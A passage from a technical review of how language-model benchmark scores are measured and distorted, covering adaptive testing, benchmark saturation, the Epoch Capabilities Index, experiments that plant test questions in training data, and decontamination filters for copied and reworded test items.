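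That correlation is high for any curve that keeps rising, whether or not the model is improving. A stronger check is whether the result on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another that tests similar skills. With 100 questions, the predicted ranks were off by an average of 16.9 places using ordinary accuracy and 8.7 using the adaptive test. Most of this improvement came from the ability scale, since random questions scored on that scale gave an average error of 10.6 places. These averages cover whole training runs, however, so they don't directly confirm the late rise on HellaSwag.

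The method also avoids many faulty questions, because they do little to separate strong models from weak ones. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive set. Testing can also stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, that took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

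Its main weakness is in evaluating the strongest models. The method gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 reference models solved, because their results don't show whether such a question is slightly or vastly harder than the rest. A checkpoint better than every reference model quickly reaches these questions. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular updates with new results, but a company training the most capable model in the world would have to get those results from its own checkpoints.

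### How fast tests fill up

Benchmark scores have risen even among models of the same size, so larger models can't be the only reason scores approach the maximum. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used data on thousands of open-weight models to estimate, for each size and date, the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. For models with 13 billion weights, this score rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU that tests knowledge across many subjects.

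So scores on the mathematics test nearly reached the maximum without any increase in model size, while on the knowledge test small models still had considerable room to improve and larger ones stayed ahead. This makes it risky to choose a set of tests by model size alone. A model with 13 billion weights could have solved almost none of the mathematics problems when a developer chose them, while one of the same size a few years later could have had almost no room to improve.

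The figures come from fitted curves, which are usually least certain at their start and end. Leaked problems could also explain some of the rise in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a different set of competition problems, and found no clear evidence of it. They used MATH-500 scores as the point of comparison, so their method couldn't have detected leaked MATH problems.

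Models reach high scores on some tests much faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the strongest models now win more than 90% of their runs of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game they still found hard six months earlier. Those runs used the basic difficulty level, so testers can still make the test harder by moving to the game's higher levels. GPQA Diamond, a fixed set of graduate-level science questions, has no harder levels. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on it when it came out in November 2023, and about two years later the best model in Akhtar and colleagues' survey scored 87.7%.

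Testers of the most capable models have the same problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 report for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Linking old and new benchmarks can keep a scale useful after models reach the top scores on any one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ivanov used to show that models improve at equal loss, links 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the index, works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models scored on several of them. Suppose one model has a score only on an old, easy benchmark, another only on a new, hard one, and a third on both. Epoch AI can use the third model's scores to work out how much harder the new benchmark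 is, and then compare the other two models.

The index applies the adaptive test's S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, an approach set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to a question's discrimination. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models sharply when their capability is close to its difficulty, but scores quickly approach the maximum as capability rises beyond that point.

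Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian model, which finds the range of values that fit the observed scores. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Each model's published value is the average of its plausible values, with a 90% interval. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them.

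Benchmarks of equal difficulty can saturate at different rates. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 164 to 174, its expected score on WeirdML rises from about 82% to 91%. On ARC-AGI it rises from 98% to 99.8%, a difference that noise would easily hide. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% to place a model on the index. The index therefore delays saturation only as long as someone keeps adding harder tests.

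In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Three weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart had reported 166 for both its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A single overall score can hide differences between skills. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version of the index for software engineering. A developer who followed only the overall score during training could miss a decline in one skill offset by gains in another. Fable 5.1's overall score also differs between Lee's comparison, where it is 164, and the October newsletter, where it is 166. Scores can shift like this without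 any change to the model because Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results come in.

The index also has the weaknesses of its component benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, and that they can optimise for particular tests, which would make their models look more capable than they are. It counters the first problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. Poor test quality is another risk. When Epoch reviewed a group of benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to judge four.

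Combining many tests averages out some faults. A benchmark with a bad answer key has limited influence on the capability estimate for a model with results on 20 others. Leaked questions are harder to average out, since a large scrape of the web used for training may contain several of the tests. The Bayesian model uses only the scores, so inflated results would raise its capability estimate, and the 90% interval would not account for the inflation.

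## Experiments that plant test questions in the training data

Because nobody can observe what a finished model would have scored without its leaked questions, researchers can measure how much a leak adds only by causing one themselves. They insert chosen test questions a set number of times at a set point in pretraining. Then they compare the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on similar questions they held back, or with the accuracy of a second model trained without the planted ones. If they choose the planted questions at random, any difference beyond chance comes from the planting.

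In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They held back 10,000 questions from the training data and scattered the rest through it with their correct answers. Each of these questions appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, so a single training run tested several levels of repetition.

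This design fails if a planted question reveals the answer to a held-back one. The benchmarks contained many near-duplicates, such as an ARC-Easy question that asks what waves transfer to a toy boat and an MMLU question that asks what a wave transfers. Bordt and colleagues removed the near-duplicates. To check the filtering, they compared a clean model with a heavily contaminated one that scored over 97% on the planted questions. On the held-back questions, the clean model scored 41.9% and the contaminated model 42.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

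Training a second model without the planted questions takes more compute, but it lets researchers compare the two models on the same questions. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Both models in a pair were trained on almost the same text in the same order, but one model's data also included planted passages, biographies and test questions, some of which appeared 256 times. The planted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

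### How many copies it takes

The amount of other training data matters as well as the number of copies. A common yardstick, the Chinchilla rule, uses about 20 training tokens per weight and aims for the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the models that Bordt and colleagues trained at this ratio.

| Weights in the model | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
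|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Including four copies of each test question in the training data added 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the largest's. This takes very little text, as four copies of 10,000 questions would fill about 0.013% of the training data of the model with 774 million weights.

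Longer training on other text weakens the effect. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model for 15 times the Chinchilla length, 12 copies of a test question no longer made a detectable difference. Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-weight model memorized less from the same number of copies when it trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Developers now usually train well past the Chinchilla length. For example, the first OLMo model with 7 billion weights was trained for 17.5 times that length.

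Leaked questions easily raise scores on multiple-choice tests, because the correct option only has to become more probable than a few others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied a test that requires written solutions. They trained models with 34 to 344 million weights to the Chinchilla-optimal length and planted between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems in the training data. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of clean models, which solved almost nothing. With about 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. All-or-nothing scoring can make memorization seem to appear suddenly, just as it can with a real skill.

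The threshold of 100 copies can't be carried over to large models. One copy of the MATH test is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up a fifth of the smallest model's training data and about 2% of the largest model's. Schaeffer and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, so nobody knows how much the threshold would vary between repeated runs.

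The loss on the reference solutions reacted to much smaller doses. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it with

$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where *C* is the computing used in pretraining and *R* the number of copies. *E* is the irreducible loss, the level that the curve approaches as computing grows without limit. It fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. Almost every model that had read even one copy had a loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, one copy can be worth more than an infinite amount of computing spent on clean data.

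That conclusion depends on extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. For each dose, at most five model sizes determine the fit's three free parameters, and the largest model used only about 100 times as much computing as the smallest. A loss of 3.594 is a perplexity of 36, a high floor for worked mathematics. If loss kept falling slowly beyond the sizes tested, the true floor could be much lower, and a large enough clean model could match the contaminated ones.

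In the measured results, one planted copy of the test questions lowered the loss without visibly changing the score. This matters for anyone tracking a training run because loss on reference answers is less noisy than accuracy for small models, but more sensitive to leaks.

### How quickly models forget

To measure how the effect of a leak changes over time, Bordt and colleagues planted test questions during only one stretch of training. Their model with 124 million weights trained on them between one and two times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, then continued on clean text. Every number of copies still raised accuracy after another 2.5 billion tokens, but none did after 12.5 billion, even 144 copies. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text, the advantage in loss from the planted questions levelled off above zero, so new text seems important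 for forgetting.

They then repeated this in real training runs. Starting from saved OLMo checkpoints, they inserted every question from four benchmarks four times and resumed training. The 7-billion-weight model gained 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 more steps, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Scores on two benchmarks no longer differed significantly from the clean scores, while those on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense, were still about 2 points too high. If the decay was exponential, the gain halved about every 8,500 steps.

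The 1-billion-weight OLMo model gained 15 points and lost 96% of the gain within 1% of its remaining training. When Bordt and colleagues stretched the smaller model's forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' weight counts, it lined up with the larger model's curve. This suggests that a model with 5.9 times as many weights needs 5.9 times as many tokens to forget. Two models are too few to establish a scaling law, but the direction agrees with the finding that planted questions affect larger models more.

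Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. An update made at step $t_1$ has shrunk by step $t_2$ to the fraction

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step *i* and λ the weight decay. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, half of an update remains after about 23,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. When Bordt and colleagues changed only the weight decay, forgetting took anywhere from about a hundred steps to tens of thousands. It was always faster than this formula alone would predict. Models also forgot with no weight decay at all, but somewhat more slowly, so new updates must overwrite old ones as well.

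The formula needs only the training settings, so it can give a rough estimate for runs too expensive to repeat. By this estimate, the 7-billion-weight OLMo model had probably forgotten the text from the first 40% of training by the time training ended, and Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the text from the first 10%. Nobody has tested these estimates by planting questions at that scale. Early text also influences later updates, so its effect could outlast its direct contribution to the weights.

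Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained for about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal length. To save compute, they ran it and nine other experiments in the same training run, after short trial runs showed no sign that the experiments would interfere with one another. Spreading 4 copies of each question over the whole run raised scores on those questions by about 1 point, and spreading 144 copies raised them by about 19 points.

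They also planted a separate set of questions between one and two Chinchilla lengths. Most of the effect faded, but at the highest dose, 144 copies, it was still statistically significant after five more Chinchilla lengths of training. So the complete forgetting seen in the smaller model didn't fully replicate at that dose.

Oddly, the effect was also significant at the lowest dose, 4 copies, but not at 12 or 36. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically. That is plausible, but such a difference could also account for some of the surviving effect at 144 copies. They also used 90% confidence intervals, so across four doses, chance alone could produce at least one false positive up to about a third of the time. They had a matching model trained without the planted questions, and its scores on the same groups would show whether some groups were easier.

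### What a leak does to a score curve

Suppose a model's real accuracy on a benchmark is 60% when a leak adds 17 points to its score, as it did for the larger OLMo model. Over the next 25,000 steps, real accuracy rises to 63% but 87% of the inflation disappears, so the score falls from 77% to about 65%. A developer would see a 12-point drop even though the model had improved by 3 points, and might unnecessarily change the data mix or return to an earlier checkpoint.

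If test questions leak into the training data late in the run, training ends before this decline can happen. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-weight models with the planted text confined to one part of the run. The final model hadn't memorised the text when it appeared only in the first quarter, but when it appeared only in the last quarter, the final model had memorised more of it than a model trained on the same text throughout. A late leak can therefore raise the final score without producing the bump and decline that might have revealed it.

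Bordt and colleagues instead found that the model retained a question best when its copies were spread evenly over training, better even than when they fell mostly towards the end. But the two studies placed the copies differently. Bordt and colleagues scattered them all at random and later sorted the questions by where the copies landed, so even a "late" question could have early copies, whereas Wei and colleagues put every copy into the last quarter. Both found that the model retained the least from early exposure.

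A model may still retain test answers after its score has returned to normal. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of the GSM8K mathematics problems and the MBPP programming problems into the first 2 billion tokens. Scores spiked, then fell until the contaminated models were roughly level with clean ones. They then trained both kinds of model on clean problems, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and the contaminated models moved ahead again, by more than 2 points in almost every comparison.

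Each of these gaps is small compared with the noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for two independent scores near 50%, a 2-point gap is about one standard error. Kocyigit and Yildirim's error bars also leave out variation between training runs. The main evidence is that the gap is in the same direction in most models and on both benchmarks.

After fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on two tests that hadn't leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models had learned something general from the leaked problems. But GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so memorised answers or methods could help there too. HumanEval is better evidence because it is a separate set of programming problems.

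Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a contaminated model look worse. They fine-tuned their models on the separate MATH training problems and measured the loss on the test solutions. With fewer than 10 planted copies, this loss fell. At 10 copies it barely changed, and above 10 it rose.

On versions of the test problems with new numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions, so the rise on the original test didn't mean that the models were getting worse at mathematics. They had become better at predicting solutions they hadn't seen and worse at predicting the ones they had memorised. The second effect was larger on the original test, so a developer who followed only that test would have thought the fine-tuning was a mistake.

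These results don't conflict with Kocyigit and Yildirim's. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models with clean ones after fine-tuning. The five copies Kocyigit and Yildirim used are also within the range where Schaeffer and colleagues saw fine-tuning help.

Longer pretraining had a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues extended training to as much as 16 times the Chinchilla length, adding only new text. Loss on the MATH solutions fell in models with little contamination and rose in models with a lot. They trained without weight decay, so weight decay can't have caused the rise. In the smallest models, loss began to rise rather than fall at 32 copies. In models with 93 million weights, one copy was enough. Schaeffer and colleagues think larger models lose their advantage more easily, but the larger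 models may have memorised more from a few copies and so had more to forget.

### Memorised answers or a general skill

Planted questions could teach a model a skill as well as the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by rewording the MATH problems or changing only the numbers. Scores fell to between 0% and 0.04% in every case they report, with up to 316 copies of the original problems in the training data. They conclude that the gains came from memorisation, not generalisation.

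The collapse shows that the models couldn't use a memorised solution once the problem looked different. But it is weak evidence that they had learned nothing general, because clean models scored only 0.04% on the reworded problems and 0% on those with new numbers. A model that had become slightly better at mathematics would probably still have scored about zero. The loss on changed problems, which improved with fine-tuning, can reveal small gains that these scores would miss.

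Better evidence comes from tests on which clean models' scores have room to rise or fall. For example, models scored about 42% on Bordt and colleagues' mix of held-back questions, and heavy planting raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Wei and colleagues likewise found little or no improvement on unseen questions from the planted benchmarks. Accuracy fell on unseen questions from WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

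The format of the planted questions mattered too. Wei and colleagues planted some WinoGrande questions as multiple-choice questions, then tested the model on them as sentences with a gap to fill. The model became less accurate as they planted more copies. They also trained models on reworded MMLU questions, and these models failed to answer the originals. However, fine-tuning larger models on reworded questions can raise scores substantially.

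### Raising the temperature to expose recitation

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. At 1, it picks each token with the probability it has assigned to that token, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their models at temperatures up to 1.5.

Raising the temperature from 0 to about 0.56 barely changed scores. At 1, heavily contaminated models scored up to 40 times lower than at 0, and models trained with 1,000 copies dropped to the level of clean models. The reason is again the length of the answers. A model that gives each memorised token a probability of 99% reproduces a 100-token solution without error 37% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. At temperature 0 it makes no errors, because the memorised token always ranks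 first. In the largest model, with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400.

A developer can run this check without access to the training data. A sharp fall in score at temperature 1 is a reason to suspect recitation, especially if the fall is steeper for longer solutions. But the experiment had no clean model that could solve the problems. At low doses, scores fell by only about half, but they were close to zero to begin with. A capable model might also lose accuracy when random sampling disrupts a long calculation, so before relying on the check, a developer would need to know how much a clean model of similar ability loses.

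A model can also pass the check with memorised answers, so a stable score doesn't rule out a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss per token usually falls over the course of a memorised solution. In the most contaminated models, it can fall so quickly that the chance of reproducing the solution perfectly levels off above zero, however long the solution is.

### Planting questions to correct a score

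The same method can help developers correct their own scores. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately plant a few test questions at known rates. The developer measures how the model's probabilities differ between planted and clean questions, and uses this to estimate the chance $m_i$ that the model has memorised any other question *i*. The simplest correction gives suspicious questions less weight:

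$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i (1-m_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i (1-m_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model could solve 40% of a test without leaks, but 30% of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score is 58%. If the leak was random and the estimates of $m_i$ are perfect, the correction brings the score back to 40%.

The correction works less well if the harder questions leaked. Suppose the model could have solved only 10% of the leaked questions without the leak, and about 53% of the others. Its true accuracy is still 40%, but its score is now 67%, and the correction lowers it only to 53% because the remaining questions are easier than the full set. The developer must also estimate which leaked questions the model would have solved anyway. Wei and colleagues do this with a second model, and in their simulations, combining both estimates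 worked best under many conditions.

These simulations used the 8-billion-weight Hubble models and took the true scores from matching models trained without the planted questions. Ten planted questions were enough to calibrate the simplest estimates of memorisation. Those estimates identified leaked MMLU questions almost perfectly when the training data contained 64 or more copies of each. With one copy, they had a 53% to 56% chance of rating a leaked question as more suspicious than a clean one, which is little better than guessing.

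During training, a developer could apply the correction at every checkpoint to see whether a rise in the score remains. But the simulations used exact copies of the test questions. A model that has learned from a reworded version may not assign the original wording an unusually high probability, and the correction would then leave its score inflated.

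## Searches of training data for copied and reworded test questions

Researchers who plant test questions in training data know exactly what has leaked, but in an ordinary training run, developers have to look for leaked questions among trillions of tokens. They usually try to remove these questions before training, a step called decontamination, by searching for strings of text that a training document shares with a test question.

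### Matching runs of words

OpenAI set the pattern for these searches in 2020 with GPT-3. According to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024), the company put all text into lower case, removed the punctuation and looked for n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that appeared in both the training data and the test questions. The value of *n* ranged from 8 to 13, depending on the benchmark. For GPT-4, the company instead searched for three random 50-character strings from each test question.

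Searching for short runs of words causes false alarms because many harmless texts share them. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a Microsoft filter that matches runs of 13 and 7 words but exempts common 13-word phrases, such as the answer options of a question that lists every combination of "true" and "false". Searching for long runs can miss copied questions, because a few small edits to a question can break every match.

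Developers also have to decide how much of a question must match for it to count as contaminated. Suppose a question is 50 tokens long, and two separate runs of 10 tokens each appear in different training documents. A filter that looks for runs of at least 8 tokens and adds up all matches gives the question a contamination score of 0.4. If it counts only the longest match, the score is 0.2. If it looks for runs of 13 tokens, the score is zero. With a threshold of 0.3, only the first filter would mark the question as contaminated.

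Singh and colleagues compared four such scoring rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama and Pythia families. They judged each rule by the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the questions the rule did not flag. A model that scores 60% overall and 55% on the unflagged questions has an estimated gain of 5 points.

Rules that required matches longer than 8 tokens, or that ignored strings occurring only once in the training data, missed many questions on which the models seemed to have an advantage. Counting only the longest match generally worked better than adding up all matches. The best threshold varied by model, partly because larger models gained more from the same overlap. Singh and colleagues conclude that several prominent model releases underestimated the effect of contamination.

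However, the estimated gain is only a correlation. Well-known questions may appear on more web pages and also be easier. If so, a model would do better on the flagged questions even if it had learned nothing from the copies, and choosing the rule with the largest gain could favour rules that pick out easy questions.

### The same problem in other words

One MBPP question requires a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3]]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's own solution keeps unprocessed elements in a stack, takes them from the end and reverses the result. Olmo 3's pretraining data contains a function that starts at the front of the list and calls itself whenever it reaches another list. The two programs do the same job but share almost no wording.

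In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. They call training on semantic duplicates soft contamination.

To find out how common it is, they searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* measures how closely their directions agree:

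$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each test question, Spiesberger and colleagues took 100 of the most similar passages from each of five training datasets. Similar passages often share only a topic, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each passage was a duplicate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck those Flash accepted. Even above a similarity of 0.8, only 60% to 85% of the question-passage pairs were duplicates.

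They also labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the first judge. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. When the training problem was broader and included the test question, it missed 16.5% of the pairs from MBPP and 30.4% from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the judge missed some duplicates and they left most of the pretraining data unsearched. But wrongly accepted passages raise the figures, and with 500 passages per question, even a low error rate can have a large effect. If the two judges together wrongly accepted one passage in 500, and the errors were independent, 63% of questions would have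 at least one false duplicate.

This hardly affects the MBPP result, since the search found duplicates for 90% of the questions even counting only the closest matches. For CodeForces, that share was 28%, so the 76% figure is less certain.

In 63% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and 43% of those for MBPP, the two problems look different and share only an algorithm. For example, one MBPP question asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any stretch of a string. The matching training example asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each zero as +1 and each one as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

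### What standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had found. The table shows the share of pairs that each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (strings of 50 characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3 (runs of 13 words) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | less than 0.1% |
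| All tested methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These figures are low partly because of where the pairs came from. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the Allen Institute had already run its n-gram filter on the data for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The filter had therefore probably removed some duplicates with matching text before the search began. But a developer who relies on such a filter would also still have the reworded duplicates in the data.

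Spiesberger and colleagues also looked at the filters described in nine model releases. Every method the developers named worked by matching text. Google mentioned a filter based on meaning for Gemini 2.5 but didn't explain it. There are exceptions outside that group, such as the cybersecurity model in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025). Its developers searched for similar meanings as well as shared runs of 8 tokens.

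A small classifier trained to recognise duplicates might make a better filter. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two, which found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP duplicates in a test set, with few false alarms. But the test labels came from the language model judge, so the classifiers may have learned its mistakes.

### Exact copies of ZebraLogic

The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, owns which pet and so on. The copies included 70% or more of the puzzles with grids of 4 by 4 or larger. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model and has since corrected the error. Matching runs of words can find exact copies, so the problem was presumably in how the team applied its filter.

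The leak probably explains only a small part of the model's score. Olmo 3 Instruct solved 18% of the puzzles after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after a second stage that trained it on preferred answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the data for the second stage, which brought most of the improvement. They attribute the last 4.5 points to the copies, although reinforcement learning might have raised the score without them.

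### Training on half a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. Then they tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark.

The third benchmark, after MBPP and ZebraLogic, was a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning test. A program generates each story from a tree of facts, and the solver has to say which of two suspects is guilty. The duplicates in the table are new stories based on slightly altered trees. All figures are percentages.

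| Training material | Score before | Half trained on | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
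| MBPP, duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 points on questions it had not trained on, while its score on the related benchmark barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that training on some of a benchmark's questions, or on duplicates of them, improves scores on the rest of that benchmark but not on related benchmarks. It differs from memorisation, seen in Bordt and colleagues' planting experiments, which helps only with the questions in the training data.

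The difference between MuSR and MBPP makes sense because MuSR's murder mysteries all come from the same generator, so a model that learns how some of them work can solve the others. MBPP's programming tasks have less in common, and exact copies of one half raised the score on the other half by only 2.4 points. Semantic duplicates raised it by 7.2 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so this gain is only 1.5 standard errors of the difference if the scores are treated as independent.

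The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret. Rewording the puzzles gave almost no benefit, and combining rewording with shuffled clues and new categories lowered scores on both halves by more than 8 points. Many puzzles in the "untrained" half were also in the model's reinforcement learning data.

Training on similar passages that weren't duplicates changed MuSR and MBPP scores by less than 3 points, so shared subject matter alone doesn't seem to explain the gains.

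### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Half a benchmark is an unusually high concentration of test material, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to reproduce the rate at which duplicates occur naturally. Among the 0.1% of training passages most similar to an MBPP question, about 40% were duplicates, or 4 duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR because they had found no duplicates of it in Olmo's data.

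In one experiment, researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored higher than clean ones on the other 125 questions, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. Halfway through training, the clean and contaminated models did not differ on those questions. The clean model then fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, about the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects, and this fall accounts for more than half of the final gap. Both Qwen models show a clearer effect, because their clean versions also improved, but less than the contaminated ones.

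The rate of 4 in 10,000 may be too high, although Spiesberger and colleagues call it conservative. If it held for each of the 257 MBPP questions they used, about a tenth of all training examples would be MBPP duplicates, unless many examples duplicated several questions. The rate also comes from a benchmark of short, common programming tasks, and duplicates of complicated problems are probably rarer. Even among CodeForces problems, the easier ones were more likely to have duplicates.

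### Is it contamination or learning?

The evidence that the gains are shallow depends on the related benchmarks, which were poorly suited to testing this. TrueDetective, the benchmark related to MuSR, was too hard to show much, since Olmo 3 scored 28% and guessing would give about 24%. ARC-Challenge, the benchmark related to ZebraLogic, tests science knowledge rather than skill at logic puzzles.

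HumanEval was a much better match for MBPP than the other two controls, since both test writing short programs. Its score rose by 11.7 points after training on MBPP duplicates, more than the MBPP score did, which suggests that the model had learned something more general. An earlier draft, *soft contamination*, suggests that the model learned more generally because the MBPP duplicates were varied enough to require it.

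Some of the gain from training on duplicates probably came from imitating the better reasoner that wrote the worked answers. In a shorter version of the MuSR experiment, exact copies raised the score from 66% to 87.1% with answers by Claude Opus 4.5, and to 82.5% with answers by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. These results are close to the two teachers' own scores of 91.6% and 84.0%. The comparison with similar passages may not rule out imitation, because Spiesberger and colleagues describe teacher-written answers only for the duplicates. A cleaner test would be to train one model on the teacher's answers to unrelated mysteries and another on its answers to the duplicates.

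A more basic objection is that practice isn't cheating, since a programmer who has practised flattening lists can then flatten lists. Many duplicates are probably not leaks either, because people who have never seen a benchmark write the same simple functions. Developers may even want training to cover as many common tasks as possible. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid aim, but argue that developers should then disclose that their tests resemble the training data.

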